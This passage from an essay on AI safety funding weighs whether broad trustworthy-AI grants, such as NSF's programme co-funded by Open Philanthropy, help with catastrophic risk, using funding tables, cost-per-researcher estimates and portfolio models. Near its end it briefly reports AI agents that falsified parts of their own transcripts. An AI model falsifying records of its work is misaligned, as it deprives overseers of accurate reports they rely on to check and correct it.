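| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Pleasing users in conversation | 62.1% and 78.7% |
| Avoiding bias, on three tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Knowing how confident to be | 20.1% |
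| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Resisting small malicious changes to an image | −41.8% |
| Not flattering users by repeating their opinions | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

The two image results measure capability by accuracy on a standard set of pictures, and the confidence result measures it by accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. As models became more capable, they got better at recognising ethical behaviour, but they also flattered users more and knew more about weapons.

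Results in reliability research can depend on the choice of measure. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and what turns out to be true, to judge whether the model is appropriately confident. Across language models, this score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as appropriate confidence. A measure of appropriate confidence alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A grantee who reports better Brier scores may therefore have just switched to a better model.

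A high correlation between models' capability and their scores on a safety benchmark suggests that donations would add little, since companies already spend enormous sums on capability and would get the safety improvement as a by-product. A donor who pays for it separately may get it only slightly earlier. But the correlation doesn't prove this, because companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, and that training could have caused the improvement. The improvement may also come too slowly. A ranking can show that better models make fewer errors without showing that they make few enough to run a power station. The benchmark may also fail to measure what the research contributes. Ren and colleagues found that tests used in research on supervising advanced AI mainly measured the ability to answer hard questions, but a method developed with those tests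 might still help people supervise a system that knows more than they do.

A low correlation between a safety benchmark and general capabilities doesn't prove that the research would otherwise go unfunded. More capable models in 2024 were no better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, but companies have a reason to pay for defences because they dislike seeing their chatbots misbehave in the news. Ren and colleagues also warned that a low correlation doesn't show whether a benchmark is any good.

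The correlations don't separate broad work from targeted work, which complicates the argument about drift. Bias and robustness to small changes in images are standard academic subjects, and scores on neither improved much with capability. Alignment with human preferences and the supervision of advanced AI are close to the concerns of catastrophic-risk donors, and scores on the usual benchmarks for both rose with capability. So the study supports doubts about particular grants, such as those to make language models more factual, but not a general claim that broad work would happen anyway. NSF's award to Zhao and Zhang is close to such a grant, although it concerns a model's consistency, which is not the same as its accuracy. The study didn't cover the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which several NSF researchers work on.

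Ren and colleagues also thought researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, much as Larks had feared. A funder could require applicants to show an improvement with the model held constant. Ren and colleagues doubted that such rules last, because an earlier field had adopted measures that controlled for capability and later researchers gradually stopped using them. They preferred to design benchmarks whose scores don't rise just because the model is better.

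### What academics do without safety money

The 2020 forum post is the best-known attempt to estimate how much relevant research universities do on their own. Its author started with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimated the share of their work that matters for controlling very advanced AI:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is how much of the capability work also helps short-term safety, and SL is how much short-term safety work helps long-term safety. The author then applied the 80% discount to what remained. The count left out the university groups best known for AI safety, which the author assigned to the dedicated field.

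If we use invented inputs of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.65%, or about 600 of some 93,500 academics. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to about 120 dedicated researchers. Larks's review of the field for 2019 covered roughly 110, so academia would match the dedicated field even though more than 99% of its work was irrelevant. If SL is 1% instead, academia is equivalent to only about 12 dedicated researchers. The author was highly confident that academia's contribution was notable but had low confidence in the particular numbers, which seems right.

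Even Shlegeris's reply credited academics with about 30% of the work by value. If universities produce a lot of useful work without catastrophic-risk money, a donor gets that work for free and should fund something else. So although people have used the post to defend mainstream research, it gives donors more reason to read academic papers and hire academics than to fund what they already do.

A large total doesn't show that any given project would have gone ahead anyway, though. A 2023 overview of AI safety funding on the same forum estimated that academic safety research not paid for by the field's usual donors came to between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low end covers academics with an explicit interest in catastrophic risk, and the high end also includes relevant work by everyone else. The overview's conservative best guess was $1 million, partly because most of the academic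 groups known for AI safety seemed to depend on the usual donors. Universities will probably keep studying robustness whatever safety donors do, but they would do much less alignment research if those donors left.

### How scarce the money is

Critics of drift usually call catastrophic-risk money scarce. That was true in 2017, when one count put the whole field's spending at about $9 million, and still fairly true in 2019, at about $40 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now spends far more. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One recent grant of $160 million, its largest ever for AI safety, went to Resolution, a new alignment research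 organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform that makes grants itself, gives totals for each funder as of 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
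| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

These add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice because it passes through two funders, and much of it pays for policy work, training and other non-research work. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it. Without the foundation's money, the 2026 total would still be nearly three times the 2025 total. Manifund also runs a database of past grants, *Trace*, but AI assigned most of its subject labels and some of its totals are guesses,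 so it doesn't show precisely how much went to targeted research.

*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but philanthropy has grown so fast since then that it may be ahead again. UK AISI's £27 million for alignment is small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget. In the United States, NSF and the defence research agency DARPA now run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability and control as well as robustness, in one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

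Company spending is the hardest to estimate. The 2023 overview multiplied the size of the safety teams at four AI companies by a typical salary, doubled the result to cover other costs, and got about $32 million a year. That figure is surely far too low now. Companies also fund outside research. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

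Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to the technology news site TNW. Giving away a tenth of it each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* forecasts that $6.84 billion a year of this wealth would reach AI safety, strictly defined. That forecast depends almost entirely on the value of two companies, and the money becomes available mainly from 2028. A donor shouldn't plan as though it had arrived, but the prospect is another reason to doubt that money will be the main constraint for long.

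### Money or people

Large funders say they already lack people more than money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that for each grantmaker Coefficient Giving doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. He expected a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that other major funders have the same problem. Coefficient Giving also says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

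One commenter on Muehlhauser's job advertisement doubted his account, naming five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do what the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, which is to hire temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want donors other than Coefficient Giving, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them. He added that his staff spend much of their time creating new organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications.

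His answer is plausible, but it also shows that some applicants are still short of money. One small fund that Manifund describes had $1 million to give in 2026 and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. Another gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Established organisations have an easier time. FAR.AI, which works on robustness among other subjects, raised over $30 million from several funders in 2025 and planned to double its research staff, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

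In 2026, catastrophic-risk money is therefore not scarce among the largest funders, though it can fairly be called scarce for a researcher with a good idea and no reputation. When a large funder lets $5 million drift into mainstream research, it is probably giving up a targeted grant that nobody has had time to find or that just missed its standard, rather than its best one. That makes drift less harmful than it was in 2018, provided it doesn't also use up grantmakers' time.

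### What $5 million bought at NSF

Another defence of Open Philanthropy's grant to NSF is that it may have changed how NSF spent its own money. Suppose NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million share of the programme on research unrelated to AI safety, and the philanthropists would have spent their $5 million on targeted work. The grant then replaced $5 million of targeted work with $20 million of the programme's work. It broke even if a quarter of the programme was as useful as targeted grants and the rest was useless, or if all of it was a quarter as useful.

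The assumption about NSF's money is the most doubtful. The agency may have wanted to fund safe machine learning anyway, and many of the winners work in established fields, so they could probably have applied to its other programmes. Let s be the share of the $15 million that would otherwise have gone to unrelated work. The grant then produced 5 + 15s million dollars of extra work on safe learning systems. Let m be the value of the targeted grant it replaced, compared with an average targeted grant that is fully additional. The transfer rate at which the NSF grant breaks even is:

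t = 5m / (5 + 15s)

| Share of NSF's money moved from unrelated work | Extra work bought | Break-even if the alternative was average | Break-even if it was half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | $12.5 million | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | $8 million | 62.5% | 31% |
| None | $5 million | 100% | 50% |

The previous section used the first round to estimate the programme's average transfer rate at between about 4% and 22%. At those rates, even if the grant moved every dollar of NSF's money, its $5 million bought the equivalent of $0.8 million to $4.4 million of average targeted work. If it moved half, the range is $0.5 million to $2.75 million. In every case the grant bought less than an average targeted grant of the same size would have, though only slightly less in the best case.

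One of the better arguments for the grant rests on the views of Larks and Habryka, who opposed NSF's involvement. If they were right that donors in 2022 already had enough money for every good proposal, another $5 million of targeted grants would have gone to projects well below the average, and m might be a half or less. The grant could then have been the better use of the money. With m at a half, it needed a transfer rate above 12.5%, about the middle of the range, if all of NSF's money moved from unrelated work. If only half of that money moved, it needed a rate above 20%, near the top of the range.

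If NSF would have run the same $20 million programme without a partner, the philanthropists' money only freed $5 million for the agency to spend on something else and paid for no extra safety research, which is a worse outcome than any in the table. That seems unlikely, because the partners spent about a year negotiating the programme and the call included subjects that interest people worried about AI. But the time spent negotiating was also a drawback. Coefficient Giving recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

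The size of the loss also depends on the year. By one count, Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022, so $5 million was roughly 7% of a year's budget. It is about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The benefit could also be larger than the table shows if the partnership changed what NSF did afterwards. AI Forge now offers university researchers money for control and interpretability, and if the earlier programme made NSF more willing to join it, the $5 million influenced far more than $15 million of public money. But NSF might well have joined anyway, since governments in several countries were paying for AI safety research by then.

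## Whether broad funding produces catastrophic-risk researchers

Research grants also pay to train people. A doctoral student on a robotics project that does nothing about dangerous AI may later join a team that works on the problem. Generalists count this among the main benefits of broad funding. It could matter more than the research itself, since the largest funders say they are shorter of people than of money.

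Broad funding produces catastrophic-risk researchers only if it pays for students who would not have trained without it, and they learn something that targeted work needs. Some of them then have to choose that work over other jobs, including jobs at AI companies that can pay far more. They also have to start before the systems they hope to make safe arrive.

### The price of a researcher

A donor can start by working out the price of each researcher gained:

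cost per researcher gained = G / (N × c)

G is the size of the grant, N is the number of students it trains, and c is the share of them who move into targeted work.

In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a smaller project could request up to $800,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) put the cost of one graduate student at more than $60,000 a year, so at today's prices such a grant might support about three students. The share who would move into targeted work is an invented figure here, but if it were a quarter, each researcher gained would cost about $1.07 million, and if it were one in 20, about $5.3 million. At the same cost per student, the programme's whole $20 million would train 75 students and produce about 19 targeted researchers at the higher rate or four at the lower one.

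The grant also pays for research. If that research is worth 10% of what a targeted grant would have produced, a donor can subtract $80,000 from the grant's cost, which lowers the two prices only slightly, to $960,000 and $4.8 million.

Accounting for people who would have entered the field anyway changes the cost per researcher much more. Targeted grants also train students. If 60% of those students stay in the field, the formula gives a cost of about $444,000 per researcher, less than half that of the broad grant at its higher rate. But if 50% would have entered the field without the grant, the grant added only the other 10%, at about $2.7 million each. A broad grant that raises its students' chance of doing targeted work from 2% to 12% has the same cost per added researcher.

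Broad grants may therefore have an advantage in training researchers, because most of the students they fund had no plans to work on catastrophic risk, so more of them could be persuaded to. But something has to persuade them, and a student who spends three years on obstacle avoidance for drones may never meet anyone who worries about catastrophe.

### What happened after earlier programmes

The closest precedent among private donors is the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000 towards the program, mainly to help the field grow, and had more say in it than it later had at NSF. One of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten of them advanced, and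 four of those won grants.

When Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in 2017, it thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them directly, though it had little confidence in these judgements. The institute reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures measure the researchers' activity, but not how many students they trained or what those students did next.

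Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that applicants would describe a project as safety research and then continue their existing work. Larks raised the same worry about NSF five years later. Such relabeling matters for training as well as research, because a student on the project learns the supervisor's old subject. Open Philanthropy was reviewing its own grant, and the institute's staff read the review before publication, so the criticism probably deserves more weight than the praise.

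Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship that supported people instead of projects. It gave its AI Fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable, and tried to build a community of students and professors around them. This partly answers the focus argument, since fellows had a reason to think about the purpose of their research whatever their thesis topic. Comparing their careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed out would be a good test of the workforce claim.

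The training programme MATS has published more about careers. It recruits people who already want to work on AI safety, so its results are roughly the best that a broad programme could achieve. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment or control, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. One respondent worked on making AI more capable, and MATS learned of two more after analysing the data.

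Alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply. The true share working on alignment would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply worked on it, and about 90% if all of them did. MATS also had no comparison group, so the survey can't show how many of the 78% working in the field would have ended up there without the program. When asked about their publications, 78% of respondents said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. "Possibly" leaves a lot of doubt, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

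MATS asked a later cohort, its 63 scholars from winter 2023–24, what they might have done instead of the program. Of respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. At least some of them would have worked on alignment that winter anyway, although probably less well.

MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 responses. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because engaged alumni are more likely to answer. Respondents most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21) as benefits. A doctoral student on a robotics grant also gains skills and a stronger CV, but the student's connections and references will mostly come from robotics, so they will help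 less in getting a job at an AI safety organisation.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and found that around 80% of alumni stayed in AI safety, roughly the same share as at MATS. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and the author relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements to decide who counted. The author also estimated that about 4.5% had taken roles outside the safety teams at leading AI companies. Some people trained with safety donors' money therefore end up helping to build the systems that worry those donors.

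### Surveys that start from the wrong end

Coefficient Giving has larger numbers, but on a different question. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by one of its grantmakers, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team funded. A quarter named a university group, and 20% named 80,000 Hours.

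The survey sampled people who were already in the field or close to it. It can show that many of them once belonged to a university group, but it can't show what share of group members entered the field, which a donor needs to know. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and may have primed respondents to mention its grantees by running the survey itself. It acknowledges both problems.

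Most of the common influences listed were groups, writers, events and training programmes concerned with effective altruism or AI risk, and none was a mainstream research grant. This is weak evidence against the workforce claim, because Coefficient Giving's sampling method would have missed many academics who came to the subject through their own research. But if broad grants were a major route into the field, at least a few respondents would probably have mentioned one.

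Figures for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, are useful because they start with everyone the courses reached. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, over 7,000 people have come through BlueDot, and almost 1,000 of them, or about 14%, now work full time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with only some of these careers, supposing that the courses made each person about 10% more likely to join the field. That would amount to nearly 100 extra careers, or about 1.4% of the people reached.

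BlueDot's students chose to take a course on AI safety. Students on a general reliability grant have shown no such interest, though they spend years on technical research, while a BlueDot student may spend a few weeks reading. None of these surveys followed students on grants like NSF's, so any rate for them is a guess. It seems reasonable that between 1% and 10% would move because of the grant, at a cost of $2.7 million to $27 million per researcher. The 25% in the worked example would mean that robotics students convert at a higher rate than people who signed up to learn about AI risk, which would need explaining.

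### How many researchers there are

A few extra people mattered more when the field was tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 100. The author estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and its publications, and called the results intuitive guesses. A reader pointed out that revisions to earlier years had all been upwards and thought the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. The author attributed part of the revision to a change of method.

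University groups make up about a fifth of the technical total. They include ten people in Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin-Madison, one of the universities with an NSF project, and nine in Jacob Steinhardt's group. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 money supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a major machine-learning conference, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field. But Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers on AI safety, so the workshop is better evidence that grants help people already in the field recruit others than that grants convert people directly.

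The 19 researchers in the worked example would increase a technical field of 600 by about 3%, and the four at the lower rate would increase it by less than 1%. According to 80,000 Hours, two organisations that train people for the field estimate that AI safety programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 alone. Those programmes are short, and many of the fellows will not find jobs, but 75 doctoral students add little to that number.

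Even a small number of doctoral students could still be valuable, because the field is short of experienced people. Reviews of hiring in 2026 describe plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, so organisations mainly hire people who can work alone from the start. Several years of independent research prepare someone for that better than a three-month fellowship does. Only 20% of the alumni in the 2024 MATS survey had a PhD. Defenders of broad funding can reasonably argue that universities provide research experience that the fellowships don't, although a new PhD graduate is still some way from being a senior researcher.

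### Whether dedicated programmes drift too

A training programme set up to reduce catastrophic risk may also produce ordinary machine-learning research. If it does, the gap between dedicated and broad training is smaller than it appears from the career figures, because a job labelled AI safety may involve no work aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

In 2026, someone tested this by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro assess papers from MATS. For each paper, Gemini judged whether the work was meant to reduce existential risks from highly capable AI, and whether it was meant to stay relevant to a strong superintelligence. Gemini answered yes to the first question for all of the first ten papers. It answered yes to the second for nine, with reservations about one whose auditing techniques may stop working on more capable systems. The exception was a set of tests of models' situational awareness,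 because a superintelligent model would get everything right.

The ten-out-of-ten result is open to doubt. Gemini, a language model, did the rating, and nobody in the published exercise checked its ratings against human judgement. On existential risk, the prompt required an explanation only for a yes. The exercise also included no mainstream papers for comparison, so Gemini might have rated even a paper on drones as having an existential purpose. Running the same prompt on papers from NSF's projects would take little effort and show whether Gemini can tell the two kinds of work apart.

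The exercise also measured only stated aims. These are relevant to drift, and the researchers at least wrote as though catastrophic risk was their reason for doing the work. But stated aims don't rebut Wentworth's complaint about easy problems, because a paper can explain in its introduction how it aims to prevent a catastrophe and still do nothing to prevent one.

### Whether students would finish in time

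A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 would usually finish around 2032. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when that student would be in the first year. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, when the student would be middle-aged.

The 2028 date is a company's target for a system that does research, so a donor who takes it as the deadline for safety research is treating a corporate goal as a forecast. The 2050 date is the experts' median forecast for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. A system could do dangerous things long before it reached that level, so a donor who takes 2050 as the deadline is probably allowing too much time.

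The cost of a researcher who arrives early enough to help is the cost per researcher divided by the probability of arriving in time. With a 90% chance of being in time, the $1.07 million researcher costs about $1.2 million. With a 30% chance, the same researcher costs about $3.6 million, and the $5.3 million researcher costs nearly $18 million. This calculation slightly overstates the cost of funding doctorates, because students produce research before they graduate, and a thesis from 2032 may include a useful paper from 2029. The overstatement doesn't apply to students who change subject only after graduating.

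Shorter programmes lose much less of their value if advanced AI arrives soon. One participant in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and concluded that most such programmes look good even on very short timelines. Another, who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. This commenter favoured already putting less effort into the early stages of recruitment.

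Somebody else replied that these people do most of their good outside research, for example by helping others understand the stakes or making it easier for governments and companies to coordinate. The sceptic accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but said that newcomers who can't contribute to research will have trouble finding mentors and collaborators. The sceptic added that even managing a team of AI agents could be automated if the manager knows little about AI safety.

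If AI systems take over much of alignment research, people will still have to choose the problems and decide whether to believe the answers. The July agents that falsified parts of their own transcripts show why leaving this to AI would be risky. A doctorate in verification or testing is good training for checking another researcher's claims, so some broadly trained people might become more useful as research is automated. However, the work may need a few experienced people more than many new ones, and it will need them soon.

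A donor who expects dangerous systems within a few years could look for people who have those doctorates and help them change subject. Governments and universities have already paid for their training. MATS paid participants $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of the alumni it surveyed said they would have come without a stipend. If a three-month place costs $50,000, including mentors, housing and offices, and one participant in ten moves into targeted work only because of it, each additional researcher costs $500,000. That is about half the broad grant's cost per researcher at its higher conversion rate, and these researchers can start within months.

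## Whether a broad portfolio is a hedge

Generalists also defend broad funding as a hedge, meaning an investment that does well when the main bet fails. A shop that sells sunscreen can hedge against a wet summer by stocking umbrellas. A second brand of sunscreen gives customers more choice, but it also sells poorly in a wet summer. Anyone who calls broad work a hedge therefore has to say what the main bet is and how it might fail.

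A bet on targeted work can fail in three ways. The catastrophe may be so unlikely that there is little to prevent. It may come by a route the grantees did not study, such as the slow collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Or the grantees may study the right route but choose a method that doesn't work.

Broad work covers the first possibility, that no catastrophe is coming, only for a donor who also values its ordinary benefits. Safer cars, for example, save lives whether or not AI ever threatens humanity, so the hedge works for optimists. A donor who wants only to prevent a catastrophe, even a generalist, gains nothing from it in that case, because there was no catastrophe for a grant to prevent.

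Uncertainty about the route and the method is a reason to fund varied work, but that work doesn't have to be broad. Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) recommended that teams work on long-term safety from different assumptions, because nobody knows the design, algorithms or objectives of future systems. She accepted that some of this research would turn out to be useless, but every team in her portfolio is trying to make advanced AI safe. A donor who mainly funds work on detecting deceptive models could follow her advice by also funding secure isolation, defences against misuse and a design such as LawZero's.

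A generalist can reply that targeted teams only cover routes to catastrophe that somebody has thought of, while broad work may happen to help with one nobody foresaw. That is possible, but the donor could also pay people to look for neglected routes, and they would probably find more of them than a study of drones in wind would cover by luck.

### How to divide the money

A simple model shows how much a hedge should get. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, which has probability p, a catastrophe threatens and only targeted work helps. In the second, only the ordinary benefits of broad work matter. Let a and b be the stakes in the two worlds, and let x be the share of the budget that goes to targeted work. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, the expected benefit is:

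pa ln(x) + (1 − p)b ln(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, so the marginal benefits are equal:

pa / x = (1 − p)b / (1 − x)

Solving for x gives the targeted share:

x = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose p is 0.2, a is 10 and b is 1. Then pa is 2 and (1 − p)b is 0.8, so the donor puts 2/2.8, or about 71%, into targeted work and the remaining 29% into broad work.

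The donor in this model tries to do the most good on average, without regard to risk, and divides the money only because returns diminish. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, targeted work would produce 2 units of good for every 0.8 from broad work, and the donor would fund only targeted work.

Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many different problems, notes that the rate of new drug approvals in the United States has stayed roughly steady while research spending has grown exponentially. He expects the pattern to fail early in a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. He also cites a count of leading researchers that, in young fields, fits a square root better than a logarithm. With square-root returns, the donor in the example would put 86% into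 targeted work.

Logarithmic returns are also a poor fit for a problem that requires a large fixed amount of work. The Global Priorities Project, which studied how to prioritise research, gave the example of a task with a known, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish the task with less, so a small hedge there may achieve nothing.

If broad work also helps in the first world, each broad dollar counts there as t targeted dollars, where t is the transfer rate. The targeted share becomes:

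x = [pa − (1 − p)b × t / (1 − t)] / [pa + (1 − p)b]

| Transfer rate | Share for targeted work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 71% or more | 0% |

If transfer is about 4% to 22%, as estimated earlier for NSF's programme, the targeted share falls only to between 70% and 63%. Targeted work can also do ordinary good, since a method for controlling dangerous agents may help a company stop its agents from deleting the wrong files. If a targeted dollar did 10% as much ordinary good as a broad one, and broad work did nothing against catastrophe, the targeted share would rise to 79%.

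The formula applies to all funders' combined spending, so a donor's best split depends on what others already spend. Suppose other funders already spend $900 million on broad work and $100 million on targeted work, and a donor has $100 million to add. The best total for targeted work is about 71% of $1.1 billion, or about $786 million, so the donor should give all $100 million to targeted work. A donor who instead splits their own money 71/29 adds to the hedge that governments and companies have already funded, and which is already too large according to the donor's own estimates of p, a and b.

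### Dividing researchers among rival methods

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem: how to divide researchers, rather than money, among competing approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising, so every chemist uses it. They never find the structure, because in this case only guesswork would have succeeded.

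Kitcher asked how someone in charge of the N researchers should assign them. In the simpler version of his model, the chance that method i succeeds with n researchers is pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)), where pᵢ is the chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the method responds to more people. He assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number to put on the first method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

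Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.1, and the methods have chances of 60% and 20% with unlimited effort. Under the formula, about 55 people should work on the better method and 45 on the other, which gives about an 80% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone worked on the better method. With only ten researchers, all of them should use the better method. A field should therefore concentrate while it is small and spread out as it grows, much as O'Gara argued when he imagined an AI safety field of 10,000 people.

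In the other version, a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of researchers. The community should split between two methods if fewer than half of its researchers are enough to realise the full promise of either, but should all work on the better method if that takes everyone. A donor who spreads money over dozens of subjects may leave each one too small to make much progress.

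Kitcher also gave the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force was strong enough to move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on the theory. Kitcher thought it was good for geology that they did, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

This supports dividing effort among rival ways of preventing a catastrophe, which could include a neglected targeted method. It supports a broad project only if that project has some chance of preventing a catastrophe, and for a study of drones in wind that chance, p₂, is close to zero. The model also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a proposed structure against other evidence, but there is no agreed way to confirm that a very capable AI system is safe. So a community may divide its effort sensibly, produce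 the right answer and still adopt the wrong one.

Kitcher thought ambition might produce a good division of labor without anyone in charge. If each researcher wants to win a prize for solving the problem, some will leave the crowded method for one with fewer rivals. In the example above, about three-quarters would end up on the better method. This works less well across disciplines, because a roboticist can have a distinguished career without anyone asking whether her work prevents a catastrophe.

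Later philosophers disputed much of this. Viola (2015) argued in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as an invisible hand. Funders are such institutions, so they can't count on researchers' ambition to correct a badly chosen portfolio. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon built a different model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each point in a landscape stands for a research approach, its height is the payoff, and scientists learn the terrain only by exploring it (Weisberg's project summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*).

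The landscape model fits AI safety better than Kitcher's model of two known methods, since nobody has a list of approaches with agreed chances of success. It gives generalists a reason to value explorers who start far from everyone else. But explorers in this model are looking for high ground. A mainstream researcher with no interest in catastrophic risk is exploring a different landscape, and could come across a valuable idea without recognizing its value.

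### Whether donors should avoid risk

Investors diversify partly because they can't afford to lose everything. Many writers on charity think this reason doesn't apply to people giving to help others. Brian Tomasik, an essayist, argues that altruists should generally give to the one charity with the highest expected value, because spreading the money usually lowers the expected good. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, distinguishes choices for oneself from choices for others and rejects risk aversion in the latter, though he allows that real donors may have other reasons to split their money.

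The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative. On her theory, a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them, so two people can agree on every fact and still choose different gambles. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) connected taking risks for others with how to distribute benefits and burdens among people. Someone who thinks a fair distribution favours the worst off might, for similar reasons, give extra weight to the worst outcome when gambling for others.

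This kind of caution can favour broad work, depending on what the donor is cautious about. In the earlier example with constant returns, a targeted gift has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good, and a broad gift has an 80% chance of doing 1 unit. If a cautious donor squares the chance of doing any good, the targeted gift is worth 0.04 × 10, or 0.4, and the broad gift is worth 0.64 × 1, or 0.64, so the donor prefers the broad gift.

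Suppose the donor is cautious about how the world turns out, whoever deserves the credit. Squaring the 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the worst outcome, gives 64% and raises the weight on catastrophe from 20% to 36%. Targeted work is then worth 3.6 and broad work 0.64, which makes the case for targeted work much stronger. With logarithmic returns, the targeted share rises from 71% to 85%.

An altruist should care more about how the world turns out than about whether their own grants succeed. If so, risk aversion is a poor argument for spreading catastrophic-risk funding into mainstream trustworthy-AI research, because the risk that matters most is catastrophe, and targeted work insures against it.

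A donor who distrusts every estimate of p could choose a split that does equally well in both worlds. With constant returns, that means putting one-eleventh of the money into targeted work and the rest into broad work, which produces about 0.91 units of good in either world. This is a complete hedge, but if p is 0.2, it gives up more than half of the expected benefit of a fully targeted portfolio.

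### What worldview diversification divides

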